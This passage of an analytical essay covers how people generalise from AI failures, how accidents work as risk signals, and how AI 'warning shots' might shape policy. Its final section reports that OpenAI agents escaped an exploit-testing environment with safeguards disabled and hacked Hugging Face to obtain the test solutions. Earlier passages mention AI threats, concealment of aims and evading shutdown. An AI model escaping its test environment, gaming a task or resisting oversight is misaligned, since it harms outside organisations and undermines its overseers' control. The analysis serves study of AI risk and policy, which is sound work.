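The findings on competence and morality differ. Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a person's, even when the other algorithm or person did the same narrow job. For immoral acts, the difference appeared only when the group was very broad. Manoli and colleagues suggested that people see human assistants as fairly similar to one another but humanity as varied, while they see AIs as alike whether the group is narrow or broad. They did not test this explanation,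 and the second experiment introduced the name, the broader groups and the chance to compare humans with AIs together, so it can't show which of these mattered.

The story also stated that the assistant had acted deliberately, whereas real incidents are usually less clear. When Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test, Google blamed mistaken identity. A reader who accepted that explanation might judge other AIs less harshly than the participants did.

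### How this differs from algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than the alternative. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Watching the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, made people less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

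Transference differs from aversion in that it concerns an algorithm other than the one that erred. A customer who stops using a chatbot that gave the wrong dose might be showing aversion or good sense, since an algorithm that has made a serious mistake may be unreliable. If she also expects a competitor's chatbot to fail, she has generalised to another algorithm. Longoni and colleagues argued that a general dislike of algorithms could not explain their results, because someone who disliked algorithms in general should still have expected failure after learning that the algorithms had little in common.

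People who see one algorithm perform poorly can also become less willing to use unrelated ones. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found this effect, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Richardson and colleagues proposed that a bad experience weakens people's belief that humans and AI can work well together at all.

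Biswas and colleagues studied how opinions carry over between tasks within a single AI product. They had 240 participants use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. A participant who finished one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher than another participant's began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since how well an AI checks grammar is at least weak evidence of how well it plans travel.

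Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a participant would lower it to about 70%. Biswas and colleagues therefore found that people can underreact to an AI's results in one task and still let those results affect their expectations in another. Participants saw 30 results each, so the finding may not apply to a single dramatic failure in the news.

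The closest recent replication of algorithmic transference is *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in different contexts. In all four, people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. This makes it less likely that the original effect was peculiar to American benefit offices. But Dai and colleagues offered a different explanation, which is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief readily explains why someone would expect the same chatbot to fail again. It probably explains distrust of a different chatbot only if people also believe that all AIs share this limitation, which brings the explanation close to Longoni and colleagues' account.

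### Accidents as signals

In *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident that does little harm can still cause great alarm if people take it as information about what may happen next. He called this the accident's "signal value". A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond those it directly affects, because trains are familiar and people learn little from one more crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign that worse accidents are coming.

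Slovic's main example was Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Slovic thought it might even have made people more hostile to other complex technologies, such as genetic engineering. In surveys, he and his colleagues found that people saw the most signal value in accidents involving hazards they both dreaded and felt they did not understand. Many people could describe AI agents that way, which may help explain why Australia's prime minister raised the Medicare breach at the United Nations even though the agent had apparently not reached patients' records. However, signal value describes only how people interpret an accident, and their interpretation can be wrong.

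In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, with Slovic and others, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk to explain how such signals spread. The process begins with an event or a report of one. Journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people then select parts of the information, interpret them and pass them on, which can strengthen or weaken the signal. People respond by, for example, avoiding a product or demanding a new law. Those responses have further effects, which can spread to other companies and technologies.

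A radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how fear can spread beyond the people and things that an accident affects. In 1987 scavengers took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people soon died. More than 100,000 people came to be checked for contamination, although only about 250 had been contaminated. Elsewhere in Brazil, buyers avoided the region's products and some hotels turned away its residents. Public concern can also fade while a risk remains, as may happen when newspapers cover robotaxi collisions less even though the collisions continue.

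The main criticism concerns the word "amplification". In a commentary published alongside the framework, the anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to the comparison with electronics. An amplifier makes an existing signal stronger, so the word suggests that a risk has a true size, which experts know and the public distorts. Kasperson and colleagues did not simply equate risk with experts' estimates, since they described it as partly a real threat and partly a product of culture and experience. But saying that the public has amplified a risk still requires some idea of its original size. The framework is also hard to test, because it allows a signal to grow or shrink without specifying in advance which will happen.

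The criticism matters more for AI than for radiation, which doctors in Goiânia could measure. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the danger revealed by an AI agent that breaks into a company's server, and experts disagree widely about it. The framework can help trace how concern spread from one AI company to the rest of the industry, but it can't show that the concern was excessive.

### From present failures to future danger

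Losing confidence in today's AI systems doesn't necessarily lead a person to believe that future ones could cause a catastrophe. Transference may even discourage that belief. Someone who reads about the Arkansas algorithm and concludes that AI systems can't do simple arithmetic has a reason to doubt that they will ever be capable enough to threaten humanity. Many arguments about catastrophic risk concern AI that is highly competent but pursues the wrong aims. Manoli and colleagues studied immoral acts, which are closer to that concern, but they asked about AIs in general and did not measure belief in a future catastrophe.

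*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that appealing to people directly about AI's threat to human survival may not work. It finds little strong evidence that prominent figures' warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have increased public interest in regulation.

A real incident may convince people more than warnings do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested scripts about AI risk on American conservatives and liberals. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants had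 not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible, and participants mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

This is weak evidence that the incident itself changed people's minds. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, published no scores in its summary, and did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. It had also changed the script in other ways, including by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with or without the incident, then measure their belief in catastrophic risk separately from their support for regulation. One may change without the other, because participants in July had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

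## How much one failure should change an estimate of risk

Biswas and colleagues compared their participants' reactions with the correct answer from Bayes' rule and found them too weak. The same rule can show how much a failure in the news should change someone's mind. To use it, a person has to estimate how likely the failure would be if it came from an isolated fault, and how likely it would be if it came from a cause that many systems share.

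Write C for a common cause, I for an isolated fault and E for the new evidence. If C and I are the only possibilities, the probability of a common cause after seeing the evidence is:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | I) × P(I)]

Take the pharmacy chatbot again, with numbers invented for illustration. An observer starts with a 20% probability that the chatbot has a flaw that its rivals share. She thinks a first failure is 90% likely if so, and 60% likely if the only problem is something local, such as one bad leaflet. The pharmacy then deletes the leaflet. She puts the chance of another failure at 50% under a common cause and 5% under an isolated fault. The sum is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary chatbots:

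| Stage | Common cause | Isolated fault | Probability of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the first failure | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| After a second failure, despite the fix | 90 | 24 | 79% |

The first failure barely changes her estimate, because she thought a bad leaflet was almost as likely to cause it as a shared flaw. The second changes it a lot, because a good repair should have prevented it. If the repair works and there is no second failure, her estimate falls to about 16%, below where she started. The formula doesn't include the customer's injuries. Their severity affects how much the answer matters, but it is evidence of a common cause only if a common cause makes serious injuries more likely.

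Her starting point matters too. Someone who began at 5% would end at 44% after both failures, and someone who began at 50% would end at 94%. These two people can reasonably disagree even after seeing the same events.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the company is careless. Suppose that of the 1,000 chatbots, 200 have a shared flaw, 200 come from careless companies, and 600 have an isolated fault. Suppose too that the careless companies' chatbots are as likely to fail, and to fail again, as those with the shared flaw. After two failures, a shared flaw and a careless company each have a probability of about 45%. This is why Grok's repeated failures were stronger evidence about xAI than about chatbots in general: they made an isolated fault unlikely, but the repetition alone was not evidence of a problem beyond the company.

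### One death in three million miles

Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 to 4 million self-driving miles when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. For comparison, NHTSA put the American traffic death rate at 1.17 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2017. Uber's total is uncertain because accounts differ on when it passed 2 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2018) reported that it had done so in September 2017 and was adding a million every 100 days, which implies nearly 4 million by the crash. Other accounts put that milestone in December, which implies about 3 million.

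One death in 3 million miles is 33 per 100 million, about 28 times the ordinary rate. To see how much weight that can bear, work out how many deaths the ordinary rate would predict over the same distance, then use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events:

Expected deaths = 3,000,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 0.036

Chance of at least one death = 1 − e^(−0.036) ≈ 3.5%

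If Uber's cars were as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of a death would be 3.5%, or 4.7% with 4 million miles. Either figure is low enough to be worrying. But people can easily mistake the 3.5% for the chance that the cars were that safe, which would also depend on what was known about them beforehand.

The exact 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 0.8 to 186 per 100 million miles. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of one or more deaths would have been 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of one or none would have been 2.5%. The ordinary rate of 1.2 is just inside the interval, so the death was compatible with cars slightly safer than average and with cars about 150 times as deadly as average.

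Commentators did similar sums and got very different answers. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list, the NASA engineer Smith (2018) calculated what the death rate would be if the death had happened during California's 485,000 miles of driverless testing in 2017. The result was about 200 times the human rate, though Smith warned that there were too few deaths for it to be reliable. FreightWaves' *It's happened* reassured readers that Tesla's first Autopilot death had come after 130 million miles, compared with an average of one death per 84.7 million. But at the average rate, there is a 22% chance of driving 130 million miles without a death. The comparison was also not like for like, because Autopilot was used mostly on highways and drivers were supposed to supervise it.

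Estimates like these are too high on average because people calculate them only after somebody has died, when the rate can no longer be zero. The day before the crash, Uber's record gave a rate of zero, and nobody published that as a finding. Picking out the company that had the death makes the bias worse. Suppose ten companies each drove 3 million miles and all were exactly as safe as ordinary traffic. There would be a 30% chance of at least one death among them, and a company with one death would look 28 times as dangerous as human drivers.

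Researchers can avoid the bias by fixing the period in advance and pooling every company's miles, or by starting a new count after the death that prompted the question. Stanford CIS (2018), a law-school centre on technology, took the sensible view at the time that the death might provide little statistical evidence but had come uncomfortably early in the history of automated driving.

### What Waymo's mileage can show

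Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026, about 90 times Uber's total. Waymo also counts injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Over that distance, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

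Waymo's three serious crashes are stronger evidence about its risk than one death was about Uber's, because at the human rate Waymo would have had 58 serious crashes, while Uber would have had 0.036 deaths. Waymo still has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths, since it would have had only about three deaths at the national rate.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on non-freeway streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where it drives most. Police records miss about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries, but not the figure for serious ones. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that the cars are safer than a careful driver. The totals combine years of software releases, so they don't show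 how safe the latest one is. Vehicle age explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving recent models.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

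These judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes these companies by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, but that method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

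After the institute published its study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. That is good advice for judging how often the cars crash, but less so for judging whether they have a particular defect. Waymo's average safety record was excellent in the same months that its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Those violations injured nobody, so they would not have shown up in its injury rate.

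Chatbots and AI agents have no obvious measure of use comparable to miles driven. Anthropic's four break-ins look about 50 times more common when divided by the number of transcripts with signs of internet access than when divided by the number of all transcripts it searched. Even for cars, the incidents and the miles have to cover the same driving. Abraham and colleagues divided incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles and got 1.67 per million, close to the national figure for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. They urged caution because the database includes near misses and software anomalies that no driver would report to the police. The incidents also came from several places, while the miles came only from California.

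### How to test for a common cause

Investigating a failure can reveal its mechanism, which counting failures can't. Herzberg's death was one event, but the NTSB traced it partly to how Uber's software handled objects that it kept reclassifying. The same problem could recur whenever the software's classification of an object kept changing, whether or not anyone got hurt. Engineers can check such an explanation by changing the suspected part and replaying the event. If the failure disappears, and returns when they restore the part, they have good evidence that they found a cause, though there may be others.

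The next step is to look for the mechanism in systems that have not failed yet. Suppose the observer from the pharmacy example has seen one failure, so her estimate is 27%. She gives a rival's chatbot a withdrawn leaflet and asks about a missed dose. If she thinks the chatbot has an 80% chance of answering wrongly if there is a common cause and a 10% chance if there is not, a wrong answer raises her estimate to 75% and a right one lowers it to 8%. This test is almost as informative as a second failure at the first pharmacy, and nobody has to get hurt. Unlike a second failure there, it also helps to rule out a careless company as the whole explanation.

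She should choose the rivals before she knows how they perform and report all the results, including any that pass. Albergotti's trial of Adobe Firefly was useful for this reason, although it covered only one competitor. She should also ask what the failing systems have in common besides their design. In the Irregular cases, for example, several developers had used the same testing firm.

Investigators can also watch whether a failure recurs after a local repair, if they wait long enough. If the failure used to happen at random about once a month, there would be a 37% chance of a month without one even if the repair had done nothing. The chance of three months without one would be only 5%. The system must also still be exposed to the conditions that used to cause trouble. Bing's chatbot no longer was after Microsoft capped the length of its conversations.

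### Near misses and the safeguards that catch them

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can provide evidence much sooner. A year before Herzberg's death, Fortune (2017) reported that Uber's test drivers were taking over about once every 200 miles to prevent a serious accident. The rate was improving, but at that rate drivers would have intervened 15,000 times in 3 million miles. These interventions were far better evidence about Uber's software than a single death could be.

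In each intervention, the driver caught a software failure. The blog post *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* explains that the accident rate is the rate at which the software fails multiplied by the share of failures that drivers don't catch. If the software misses something every 100 miles and drivers catch 999 out of 1,000 misses, one miss will go uncaught every 100,000 miles.

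Now suppose the drivers grow complacent and catch only 990 out of 1,000 failures. Over 100,000 miles, the failures they miss rise from 1 to 10, but near misses fall from 999 to 990, which looks like a slight improvement. Near misses are good evidence of how often the software fails but poor evidence of how well the safeguard works, so a company has to test the safeguard separately. Uber, for instance, could have regularly checked the footage of its operators.

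A perfect record may also be less reassuring than it looks, because a safeguard that misses 3% of failures still has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row. And some near misses involve no real safeguard. If a pharmacist checks every AI answer before a customer sees it, stopping a wrong dose is evidence that the check works, but if she only happens to overhear the customer, the pharmacy was lucky. Claude's false murder tip, which a spam filter happened to stop, is closer to the second case.

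### Whether old rates apply to new systems

One objection to these calculations is that they rely on past safety records. More capable AI systems may fail in ways that earlier ones could not, and people may trust them with tasks where failure does more damage. Even a long safe record for earlier systems may then not apply to newer ones. This problem already exists on a small scale with self-driving cars, since Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

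An analyst can still start from past rates, while allowing for more uncertainty and giving extra weight to tests of the new system. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers', and they point out that earlier studies found similar reductions, of 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024, even though the software had changed and the cars were driving in more places. The known cause of a failure is often a better guide than its rate, because engineers can check whether the cause is still present. For example, if training on users' ratings makes chatbots flatter people, engineers can find out whether a new model is still trained that way.

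The objection applies to alarm as much as to reassurance. If an older system's successes are weak evidence about its successors, its failures are too, unless there is reason to expect their cause to persist.

This reply works best for a system that does the same job a little better each year, as Waymo's cars do, and much less well for a disaster that no earlier system could have caused. The record would contain no such disasters even if the next system were very dangerous, so an estimate would have to depend on near misses, deliberate tests and arguments about mechanisms. People who weigh those arguments differently will start from very different probabilities, and one ambiguous incident is unlikely to bring them into agreement.

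## Whether a warning shot changes policy: theories and predictions

An incident can change the law even if it changes few people's estimates of the risk, because politicians respond to attention and pressure as well as to evidence. AI safety writers have argued for years about whether a warning shot would have this effect. Political scientists have studied the same question using oil spills, plane crashes and nuclear accidents, and found that even a large disaster doesn't guarantee a new policy, let alone a good one.

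### Focusing events

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the American government's agenda, introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984. He used it loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term so that researchers could count such events. By his definition, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm in one place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

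The 2010 flash crash fits this definition well. Robodebt does not fit it, because it harmed people one at a time over several years. The Medicare breach fits only in part, since Australian officials knew about it for almost two weeks before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in this sense, because it spread over months and experts had long expected a pandemic. It still dominated Congress and the news, so an issue can reach the agenda without a sudden event.

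Birkland argued in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that an event's effect depends on its type and on the groups already concerned with the issue. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and talked about oil spills in general. In 2024, Google similarly described hallucinations as a problem with all large language models.

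Legislators can pass a law after a disaster without having learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish instrumental learning, which concerns whether existing rules and programmes work, from social learning, which concerns what the problem is and what causes it. Many laws passed after disasters involve neither kind of learning and only give existing programmes more money. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Congress mostly responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it had the power and the votes to pass.

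In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) revised, in light of such cases, his assumption that an event narrows the debate to the causes it reveals. He proposed that an event first produces many explanations and remedies, and that politicians then discard the ones they can't afford, pass or defend in court. Groups that want change should therefore press their ideas quickly, while groups that oppose it can wait for attention to fade.

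### Policy windows and the issue-attention cycle

Kingdon explains why timing matters by describing three "streams" that usually run separately: problems, policies and politics. A "policy window" opens when they meet. Suppose a patient dies after taking a pharmacy chatbot's advice. The death supplies a problem, but a new law also needs a workable proposal, such as compulsory review by pharmacists, and politicians with a reason to support it. If nobody has drafted the proposal, the window may close before anyone can.

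A ready-made proposal can also pass because it is available rather than because it addresses the cause. Birkland points out that the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, consisted largely of measures that conservatives had wanted for years. The official commission to investigate the attacks did not begin work until more than a year after the attacks.

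Kingdon thought that events often need an "accompaniment", such as a concern people already have or a second, similar event. A second accident soon after the first can suggest a trend when one alone might look like a fluke. But an apparent trend across AI developers may reflect one shared supplier, such as Irregular, which tested several developers' models.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first the problem exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and is confident of solving it. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost. Their interest then declines, and finally the issue gets only occasional attention for a long time, though the problem may be as bad as it was at the start.

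*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, tested the theory and found that government organisations were most active when public concern peaked or just after. This suggests that advocates have little time, but a law passed at the peak can outlast the public's interest, as the Oil Pollution Act did.

What the public is worried about may also matter. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Daniel Schiff on social media and Congress. Public attention to AI influenced what members of Congress discussed when it was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

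### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve pressure but then stuck open. The instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, and they reduced the emergency supply. The core partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that about 2 million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

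The reforms dealt with the causes that investigators had found. The NRC revised its requirements for operator training, staffing and control-room instruments. It stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and required plants to report significant events immediately. The industry set up its own body to police safety, and plants began sharing information about problems. The NRC has an interest in presenting its reforms as a success, but the reforms are a good example of instrumental learning.

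Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open in a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the operators in Pennsylvania never received the warning.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the decline of the American nuclear power industry was well under way by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. By then the industry had already lost its privileged position in Washington. Many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth. It probably hastened the decline, but anyone who looked only at what happened afterwards would overestimate its effect.

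The nuclear industry was also much more eager to testify about Three Mile Island than the oil industry was about *Exxon Valdez*. Birkland explains that the nuclear companies presented the accident as a success because their backup systems had prevented a disaster. An AI developer whose monitoring stops an escaped agent could make the same argument, which would be fair about the monitoring but wouldn't explain why the agent escaped.

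### From fire alarms to warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made an influential case against waiting for a clear signal in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it.

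Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm provides evidence of a fire and also creates common knowledge. Everyone knows about the alarm and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for AGI. Experts would keep disagreeing after each advance, and people who worried openly would still risk embarrassment.

His essay concerned the approach of AGI, and people can agree that AGI is near without thinking it dangerous. Events have also weakened his point about embarrassment. In May 2023, hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement made the concern more respectable without any disaster, although it did not produce agreement.

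In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, asked LessWrong users for examples of plausible warning shots. He suggested an AI that tried to take over the world but got no further than North Korea. Some participants in the debate doubted that anything so convincing would happen, because an AI might be too weak to frighten people until it was capable enough to succeed.

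Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, replied that year that this standard was too strict. He expected AI systems to embezzle money, threaten their users and conceal their failures, and thought such incidents would persuade most people that there was a serious problem. Developers would gradually eliminate obvious misbehaviour, perhaps leaving only systems patient enough to hide their aims. Whether earlier failures served as a warning would then depend on "how much people are willing to generalize".

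Sydney's threats in 2023 closely matched one of his predictions. But much of the press treated them as a curiosity, so he was more clearly right about the incident than about its effect.

### Would a serious incident curtail AI research?

People who expect a disaster to bring strict limits often say that "regulation is written in blood". The history of other technologies partly supports them. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes how incidents shaped the rules for cars and aircraft, and expects the same for AI. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. These deaths helped shift policy from teaching drivers to avoid collisions towards making carmakers protect people when collisions happened. But cars had been killing people for more than sixty years before that shift, even though nobody doubted that cars were involved.

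In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that if governments could not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, they would not manage the harder task of restricting AI research. He had told colleagues in 2021 to treat COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. In May 2025 the American government ordered a pause in federal funding for some of the virus research. That counts partly against his argument, but the pause came five years after the pandemic began and followed a change of president, which Kingdon would assign to the politics stream.

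A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that even a major disaster might not change sceptics' minds. The institute asked a small group of them how future events would affect their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage would raise their typical estimate from 0.1% to only 0.25%. The estimate would rise to 1% if independent evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

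Evidence of a dangerous ability would therefore shift the sceptics' views more than a large death toll would. But the first result is ambiguous, because some sceptics may have given a low estimate on the expectation that a disaster would prompt strong safety measures and so reduce the remaining risk.

### Why people need a prior explanation

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argued in 2025 that a disaster would usually lead to confusion. She imagined an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

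Elmore concluded that an incident works as a warning only if people already know that such an event would indicate danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The Dutch benefits scandal supports her point about recognition, since officials took years to see that their cases were connected.

One weakness of her remedy is that people who have learned to expect danger from AI may interpret an ordinary bug as confirmation. Campaigners could reduce this problem by stating in advance which incidents would support their view and which would not, and by asking politicians and companies to do the same. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that much stronger regulation should depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". This is a start, but he did not say what evidence would be enough, so he could always ask for more.

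### Conditions for an effective warning

In 2026 advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed a more detailed list of conditions. A warning shot has to happen early enough for governments to act and make a strong impression over a short time. It must also surprise people, and they must attribute it to AI. It has to turn them against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. The advocates applied most of these conditions to several scenarios, including the following two:

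| Condition | A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help | An AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Likely | Doubtful, because people are used to cyberattacks |
| Attribution to AI | Very difficult, as scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 | Easier, because the attack's speed or a developer's logs may reveal AI |
| Backlash against AI | Doubtful, because AI would help with the medical response | Doubtful, because defenders would want AI too |
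| Likely response | Better preparation for pandemics | More AI for cyberdefence |

An incident's disruption to daily life may affect policy more than its technical sophistication. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid were more advanced but made less of an impression abroad.

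The requirement for a backlash makes sense if the aim is to stop AI development, but it is too strict for more modest aims. Three Mile Island led to better-trained operators and more inspectors without an order to close every reactor.

### How a shock could make things worse

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in 2022 that a warning shot could do more harm than good. The strictest rules would probably apply where developers were already most careful, so those rules might slow careful developers and let reckless ones get ahead. Frightened politicians could adopt bad rules that would be hard to undo. An incident might also persuade governments that AI was powerful and that they should invest more in it.

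One event can have opposite effects on different people. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced Elmore that AI was an urgent danger, and she left her job to campaign against it. The release also led companies to spend far more on building similar systems.

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that governments might act on AI without a disaster, because an AI catastrophe, unlike most accidents, could kill politicians too. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. The comparison also supports Bensinger's worry, because governments that recognised the potential of nuclear weapons raced to build them.

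### Predictions that events can test

These theories are easy to defend after the fact, so a fair test has to settle in advance which incidents count, what to measure and how long to wait. DeLeo and colleagues, for instance, counted references to disease outbreaks in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* for each quarter over 25 years. Researchers could do the same for AI incidents. The arguments above suggest these predictions:

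| Based on | After a serious AI incident | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Birkland | Proposed causes and remedies multiply, then narrow | Legislators agree on one cause from the start |
| Kingdon | Most new rules come from proposals that already existed | Legislators mostly start from scratch |
| Downs | Attention falls as the costs of acting become clear | Attention stays high for years without new incidents |
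| Yudkowsky | Experts still disagree about whether to act | Most experts soon agree |
| Christiano | Smaller failures recur, and most people come to see a serious problem | People keep dismissing each failure separately |
| Elmore | People who already knew the arguments about AI risk respond more strongly | People who had never heard them respond just as strongly |
| Bensinger | Investment grows, and new rules mainly slow careful developers | Development slows, including at careless companies |

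Kingdon's prediction is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare new laws with earlier bills. Testing Elmore's requires surveying the same people before and after an incident. Investment was already growing quickly, so further growth would support Bensinger's prediction only if it exceeded forecasts. Birkland measured effects over two years, so the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can't provide a full test until 2028.

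Counting new laws would measure attention better than learning. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare what each law requires with what investigators found. If an agent escaped because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet, a rule requiring developers to isolate and check such environments would be evidence of learning, but a rule requiring chatbots to remind users they are not human would not.

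## The dispute over OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to what AI safety writers had meant by a warning shot. AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, and the damage was limited. OpenAI soon accepted that its agents had done it, so the dispute has been about the cause. Some people blamed the agents' behaviour, while others blamed OpenAI's test setup or its managers' decisions.

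### How the incident became public

Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an "autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish, mostly over one weekend. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users share.

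OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI model can exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that they had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions.

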